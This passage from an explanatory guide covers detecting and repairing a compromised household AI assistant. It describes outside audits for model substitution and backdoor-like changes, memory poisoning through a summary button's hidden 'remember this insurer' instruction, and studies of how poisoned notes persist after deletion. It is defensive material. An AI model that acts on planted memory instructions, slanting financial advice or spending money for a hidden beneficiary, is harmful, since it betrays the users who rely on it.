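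They can share much less if the app reports only whether the chain got this week's recommendation, without naming the product. The app can also add noise with a technique called randomised response. Before each report, it tosses a virtual coin. On heads it reports the truth, and on tails it tosses again to choose "yes" or "no", so a single "yes" proves little about the household.

The noise makes the test slower. A true share of 20% produces "yes" in 35% of reports, and a true share of 30% produces it in 40%, so detecting the smaller difference takes about 573 reports instead of 109. Pooling reports makes this kind of privacy practical, because a thousand households would send that many in two days, while one household would need five and a half years.

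The protection weakens if the same household reports every week for years, because the noise averages out and the couple's habits become visible. The app should limit how often each household reports. Someone also has to decide in advance which companies to count, so a beneficiary that nobody suspects won't appear in the totals.

### Detecting a changed model from outside

The couple could also watch for changes in the model itself. Two recent methods do this using only the text the model returns. Both were tested on endpoints, the connections through which companies offer models to programmers.

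Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, check whether an endpoint really serves the model it advertises. A provider might save money by quietly sending some requests to a cheaper model. The audit has four steps:

1. Send 200 ordinary prompts and keep one answer to each.
2. Run a genuine copy of the advertised model and calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it.
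3. Adjust for the provider's settings, such as how much randomness it allows, because these affect all the answers together.
4. Count the answers that are still more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected. Too many of them suggest that another model is writing some of the answers.

The researchers set the limit for step 4 by running the audit on the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, which gave limits of five to eight surprising answers out of 200. On 26 ordinary honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. In 13 of 16 test settings, the audit had at least a 69% chance of detecting a substitute that wrote 10% of the answers. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took a few minutes of computing.

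The audit performed worst when the substitute closely resembled the advertised model. When the developer's own platform served the previous release of the same model and gave long answers, the audit detected the substitution at most 7% of the time, even when the older release wrote a quarter of the answers. The audit also flagged an honest endpoint in 79% to 99% of attempts when that endpoint added its own system prompt.

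That makes the method a poor fit for most consumer assistants, because they nearly always have a system prompt and their developers rarely release a copy of the model for comparison. It would suit someone who runs OpenClaw with an openly available model from a hosting company.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model without having a copy of it. The method uses border inputs, which are prompts where two possible first words of the answer are almost exactly tied. With randomness set to its minimum, a model normally gives the same first word every time, but on a border input it alternates between the two. A tiny change to the model can break the tie and stop the alternation.

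To find border inputs, the researchers send many very short prompts three times each and keep those that don't get the same answer every time. They then sample each border input 50 times as a baseline. A later check samples five border inputs three times each, for a total of 15 requests.

The researchers tested the method on nine small models they had deliberately altered. Its score was the chance that it rated an altered model as more suspicious than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 50%. The method scored about 90% with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year, while the best other method that used only the model's text scored 61% at the same price. When the alteration was just a single step of extra training on one example, the method still scored 87%.

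This sensitivity could help reveal a backdoor even if nobody tries its trigger, because training a backdoor into a model changes its weights, which may break a tie on an unrelated prompt. However, Chauvin and colleagues did not test backdoors, and a dishonest provider could easily recognise such odd prompts and answer them with the old model. The method also requires control over the randomness setting, which consumer apps rarely offer, and it found border inputs on only about three quarters of the 131 commercial endpoints tried.

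### What an alarm means, and what silence means

Chauvin and colleagues also watched 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. In one case, according to a public changelog, the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer and larger one. The researchers did not establish a cause for the other changes, and none is known to have been hostile.

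At that rate, the average endpoint would change more than twice a year. If the chance of an insider slanting a given model is 1 in 10,000 a year, as in the earlier illustration of the household's provider, an insider would be behind only about one in 24,000 detected changes. Most of the rest would be updates, cheaper versions of the same model, new hardware or mistakes. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's systems went unnoticed for weeks and, at their worst, degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

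An alarm about recommendations is also weak evidence at first, since a price cut or a new branch nearby could explain the change. It becomes more serious if the clean copy doesn't share the preference and the couple don't recognise the note that led to it. If the same slant appears in every household's assistant on the day of an update, that suggests the cause is the model or the provider's instructions instead.

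The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that the assistant hasn't been compromised. A model that favoured an insurer from the day the couple signed up has not changed, so no test for change will flag it. A planted memory doesn't change the model, so checks like those of Chauvin and colleagues can't detect it. Even under ideal conditions, the one-year test misses a real ten-point rise one time in five.

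If the couple find an innocent explanation for an alarm, they should start a new count from the new share. Otherwise, the chart will keep raising alarms about a change they have already accepted, and they may not notice if someone makes another change.

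## Responding when an assistant may be compromised

When someone finds a planted note, it is better to stop further harm first and delete the note later. Deleting it immediately destroys the best evidence of how it got in, and the assistant may go on behaving the same way because other notes already repeat it.

### Seven steps, in order

1. Suspend consequential actions. The couple withdraw the assistant's right to pay and send mail, and switch off its background runs and memory saving. They use the bank's and mail service's own settings where they can, because a hijacked assistant might ignore an order to stop. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises that containment should be reversible and should stop ongoing harm first. Pausing access meets both conditions, but wiping the memory isn't reversible.
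2. Preserve the memory and logs. The couple export the memories, conversations, settings and list of add-ons, and keep the copy where the assistant can't reach it. The copy shows when the note appeared, and they can use it to put back anything they delete by mistake.
3. Revoke credentials. From a device they trust, they change passwords, sign out every session and cancel the access keys that add-ons hold. An intruder who still has access could undo the repair. This step normally follows the copying, because disconnecting a service can cut off its records, but it comes first if a thief is active in the account.
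4. Find the entry point. Otherwise the same sender or add-on can plant the note again. The Isle of Man centre suggests using the logs to establish which sessions were involved, what the assistant read, which tools it used, whether data left and whether any settings changed.
5. Restore a clean state. The right repair depends on what step 4 turned up.
6. Test the result before giving back the right to pay.
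7. Review past decisions, because a clean memory doesn't cancel a bad insurance policy. Anything with a deadline should move to the front of the queue.

Published guidance for organisations is structured in much the same way. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026) puts containment, eradication and recovery in one phase, after detection and analysis. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) is for security practitioners, and OWASP gives separate advice on attacks against AI systems, supply chains and outside model providers. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) warns that recovery, which once took a day or two, now often takes weeks or months. It recommends sharing lessons as soon as they emerge, and cites playbooks from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, as examples of step-by-step procedures. A household's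 playbook could be one page listing where to switch off payments, how to export the assistant's memory and whom to call.

### What the user, an employer and the provider can each do

| Step | User | Employer | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend | Withdraw permissions, turn off memory | Disable a connector for all staff | Freeze actions or memory writing on affected accounts |
| Preserve | Export memories and chats | Keep email, web and audit logs | Save the model version, system prompt and retrieval records |
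| Revoke | Change passwords, disconnect add-ons | Cancel staff sessions and keys | Cancel an add-on's keys for every customer |
| Find the entry point | Search their own mail and chats | Search for the same link across the organisation | Compare many customers' accounts |
| Restore | Delete or re-enter notes | Reinstall approved add-ons and settings | Restore backups, trace copies, replace the model |

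Most assistants let users view their stored memories, according to Microsoft. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the list is under Personalization in the chat settings, where the user can remove individual entries or turn memory off. Microsoft also suggests resetting the memory after clicking a questionable link, which is sensible once the user has saved a copy of the stored memories.

An employer that uses Microsoft's security tools can search email and Teams messages for links that try to plant a memory in an assistant, and in some setups can see who clicked them. But the search covers only the last 30 days of raw data, so the employer can't trace older clicks unless it has kept its own logs.

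NIST notes that a service provider may notice an attack before its customers do, because it can compare events across all of them. NIST also advises organisations to consider that the provider might be compromised or have a malicious insider. A contract should state who may shut a service down in an emergency and what information the provider will share. The couple have no such contract, which is another reason to keep their own copy of the memory.

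### Why the original note is only part of the problem

By the time someone finds a planted note, it may have descendants (later copies and summaries). In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) deleted or corrected source items, or changed the tools those items described, and then checked six memory systems for anything derived from the old versions. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items were still available to the assistant. These were ordinary updates rather than attacks, but a planted note would spread the same way.

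Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, gave a small model's memory an invented secret, let the system build a summary, and then deleted the original message. One direct question still recovered the secret in about two thirds of cases. It never recovered the secret from a matching memory that had not contained it. Recovery was easy because the summary was a word-for-word copy. In another test, only the secret's three parts and a public rule for joining them survived, and the models still recovered the secret in 62–99% of cases.

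Sometimes an assistant can infer a deleted memory from other messages that never state it. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets that a reader could also work out from ordinary messages, such as a booking and a dinner. They deleted the message that stated each secret, along with everything derived from it. In a memory system that retrieves whole sessions, the assistants then answered only 17–29% of questions about the secrets, so most of the secrets seemed to be gone. But the same models answered 97–99% when given the surviving evidence directly. In the same way, an assistant could infer the false preference again from the couple's past renewals with the favoured insurer.

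Deleting the original does work when the assistant has not derived anything else from it. Wang and colleagues, who built the MemPoison attack, removed the known poisoned item from the memories the assistant had retrieved, and the rate of poisoned answers fell below 3%. They also deleted the item from the store and ran the retrieval again, which supported that result. If the couple catch a note within days, deleting it is probably enough. After 14 months, they should assume that the assistant has derived other content from it.

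### Using origin records to find the copies

To find descendants, the system needs links from each note to its parents, as in MemLineage, as well as origin labels. If F is the set of planted notes, the items to check are

C(F) = F and everything reachable from F by following "derived from" links forwards.

Zhao and colleagues' method withdraws all of C(F) from use before repairing any of it, so the assistant can't act on a bad summary during the repair. It then rebuilds what it can from clean sources. When the links were complete, no affected items stayed in service. Removing 1% of the links at random left 17.7% of the affected items in service, and removing 5% left 61.8%, because a single missing link can hide everything further down the chain.

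The labels are useful even without links. In *memorywire*, Munirathinam (2026) compared seven ways of cleaning a memory that contained 30 planted entries. The score combined removing the poison, keeping useful memories and preventing the poison from returning, so both doing nothing and wiping everything scored zero. Deleting entries from untrusted sources did best, at 0.64, while searching for suspicious wording scored 0.036. When a planted instruction was mixed into a genuine note, no automatic method could remove it without also removing other memories, so a person has to edit the note. Munirathinam built both the benchmark and the winning tool, so the ranking needs an independent test.

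Deleting notes by source would also miss a note that came from a summary button but is labeled as a user's, so the couple should search for the insurer's name too.

### Four repairs compared

| Repair | What it can leave behind | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one item | Summaries, copies and purchases that followed from it | Almost nothing |
| Roll memory back to a date | Anything planted earlier; altered add-ons, instructions or model | Every note since that date |
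| Rebuild memory from trusted sources | Errors in those sources; altered add-ons, instructions or model | Details with no surviving record, and hours of work |
| Replace the model | The whole poisoned memory, instructions and add-ons | Familiar behaviour, and perhaps some abilities |

Replacing the model is the right repair for a backdoor or a secret loyalty, but a new model will read the same planted note. Zhao and colleagues compared repairs on a small model that had learned a skill from data that was later withdrawn. Repairing only the weights left 83.4% of later actions relying on the withdrawn information, because stored copies remained. Repairing only the store brought that figure to zero, but the weights kept most of what the model had learned. If bad data reached both the weights and the store, both need repair. Moving to another provider also fails to remove the planted note if the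 couple import their old memory.

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared repair methods on 150 cases in which a faulty memory had already spoiled an answer. The faulty memories included poisoned and out-of-date records. They were identified for each method in advance, so the test did not cover detection.

| Method | Corrected the answer | Failed again when rerun (share of corrected cases) | Useful memories kept |
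|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% |
| Delete everything the assistant had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% |
| Let an AI judge plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% |
| Trace the fault and redo the affected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% |
| Trace the fault and redo nearly all steps | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% |

Wiping the memory did badly, probably because it also erased genuine preferences that many answers depended on. The last method was the most durable but took about four times as many model calls as the one above it. The extra calls are worthwhile for a household making one repair.

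The tracing method kept a derived note if it had at least one trusted source besides the faulty memory. This rule is risky for the couple because it would keep a note that they "usually insure with" the favoured company. Real receipts support that note, but the couple bought those policies because of the planted one. Software can find such notes, but the couple have to decide whether the notes reflect a real preference.

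Owners shouldn't simply ask the assistant to clean up after itself. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 24 combinations of assistant, memory system and model, using one general request that didn't name the bad memory. On average, the assistants removed or neutralised the bad memory in 86.3% of cases, kept all the genuine memories they were supposed to keep in 62.5%, and did both in only 56.1%. Owners also can't predict the result from the model's name. With the same model (GPT-5.5) and memory system (A-MEM), OpenClaw did both in 93% of cases and Hermes in 24%.

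### Testing the repair

The test should take place in a new session, since the old conversation may still contain the planted text. Asking "Do you remember this insurer?" is a weak test, as the MemCut results show. The name swaps and clean-copy comparisons described earlier are better.

The tester should read the full replies rather than rely on an automatic score. Saleh and colleagues found that their scoring program gave two models a recovery rate of zero even though about three quarters of the replies in one set contained the secret. The models had put it in a part of the reply that the program didn't check.

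The couple also need to check that the assistant still has the information it should have kept, such as the boiler's age and their rule on large payments. They can then restore permissions in stages, starting with reading mail and ending with payments. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that users should be able to contest a repair after the system reports success. To allow this in a consumer product, the provider would have to keep the old records for a while and have someone look at them again.

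### A false preference from 14 months ago

Suppose that on 3 December 2026 the couple find a note dated 3 October 2025 that they prefer to insure with a company called Tarn Mutual. They suspend payments, save everything and change their passwords, then search their old conversations.

On 28 September 2025, one of them clicked a summary button on a page about flood cover. The button's pre-filled request included an instruction to remember Tarn as their trusted insurer. The note is dated October because that is when the assistant rewrote its notes.

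The provider keeps a copy of the memory from the first of each month. The copy from 1 October predates the note but already contains the original entry, so the couple should go back to the copy from 1 September 2025. If they hadn't found the click, they would have to choose an earlier copy or rebuild the memory from scratch.

That rollback removes 458 days of notes, or about 1,400 at three a day. Because the request mentioned only insurance, the couple can restore most notes on unrelated subjects in bulk from the copy they saved. They check the notes about insurance, money and health by hand, and leave out any preference for Tarn that the assistant inferred from their purchases. If they had not known the entry point, they would need to check all 1,400 notes, which would take nearly four hours at ten seconds each.

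Many consumer products won't offer old copies. In that case, the couple can delete the note and every insurance note since 28 September 2025, then re-enter their preferred excess themselves.

The next job is the advice. They begin with what they can still change.

| Decision since the click | What to check | Can they undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Home policy renewed in November 2026 | Flood cover, exclusions and price, against quotes they get themselves | Perhaps; they should check the cancellation period today |
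| Forms the assistant filled in | Any false detail about the house or the family | They can correct it now; leaving it could endanger a claim |
| Automatic renewals and saved payees | Any that they did not choose | Yes, for future payments |
| Car policy renewed in March 2026 | Price and cover | Perhaps, for a fee |
| Damage they didn't claim for | Whether the assistant advised against claiming | Only if the deadline hasn't passed |
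| Home policy renewed in November 2025 | Overpayment and gaps in cover | No; that year's cover has ended |
| Travel policy for July 2026 | Overpayment | No; the trip is over |

They can skip advice on printers and the boiler unless the tests reveal a wider slant. For each item on the list, they should also look for options the assistant never mentioned, since the log has no record of a quote it left out.

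*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that sorts consequences in a similar way. When the system withdraws a false belief, it also sets aside summaries for rebuilding, marks reversible actions for correction, and records irreversible ones. Someone still has to carry out the corrections, such as cancelling a policy.

Repairing the memory will not recover premiums for cover that has expired, pay for flood damage the policy excluded, or retrieve personal details the assistant has already sent. The couple may also have come to trust Tarn themselves. They should get their next quotes before asking the repaired assistant for advice.

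### Whom to tell, and what to ask for

The couple should tell their bank at once about any payment they did not intend, and tell the insurer about any false details on a form. They should also report the button to the provider, which can search for the same text in other accounts. If the assistant has leaked friends' or relatives' information, the couple should tell them too, although data protection law generally places no duty on a household acting privately.

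The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK equivalent require an organisation responsible for personal data to report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected without undue delay. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches, so organisations in the EU should check the current rules. An employer may have to report a breach of its staff's assistants even if the provider was at fault. A provider that handles data on the employer's behalf must tell the employer about any breach of that data.

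It is less clear whether a planted preference counts as a breach. The GDPR's definition includes unlawful alteration of personal data, which fits a false note about the couple, but it also requires a breach of security, and a regulator might not accept that clicking a button was one. Every US state has a breach notification law, but these mostly apply when someone obtains particular kinds of data, such as Social Security or bank account numbers, so they usually wouldn't cover slanted advice alone.

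Under the GDPR, the couple can demand a copy of the personal data the provider holds about them, which should include stored memories and conversations. They can also ask who received the data, and for any available information about the source of data that did not come from them. The provider normally has one month to reply and can take two more for a complex request. California residents can ask larger businesses for the specific personal information the businesses hold about them, and an answer is normally due within 45 days.

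These rights don't generally cover the model's weights, other customers' records or the full system prompt, so a household that suspects the provider itself can't use them to get everything an auditor would need. The information about sources would be the most useful evidence for finding a planted note, but a provider can't supply it if it never recorded where each note came from. The couple should make this request before asking the provider to erase anything.
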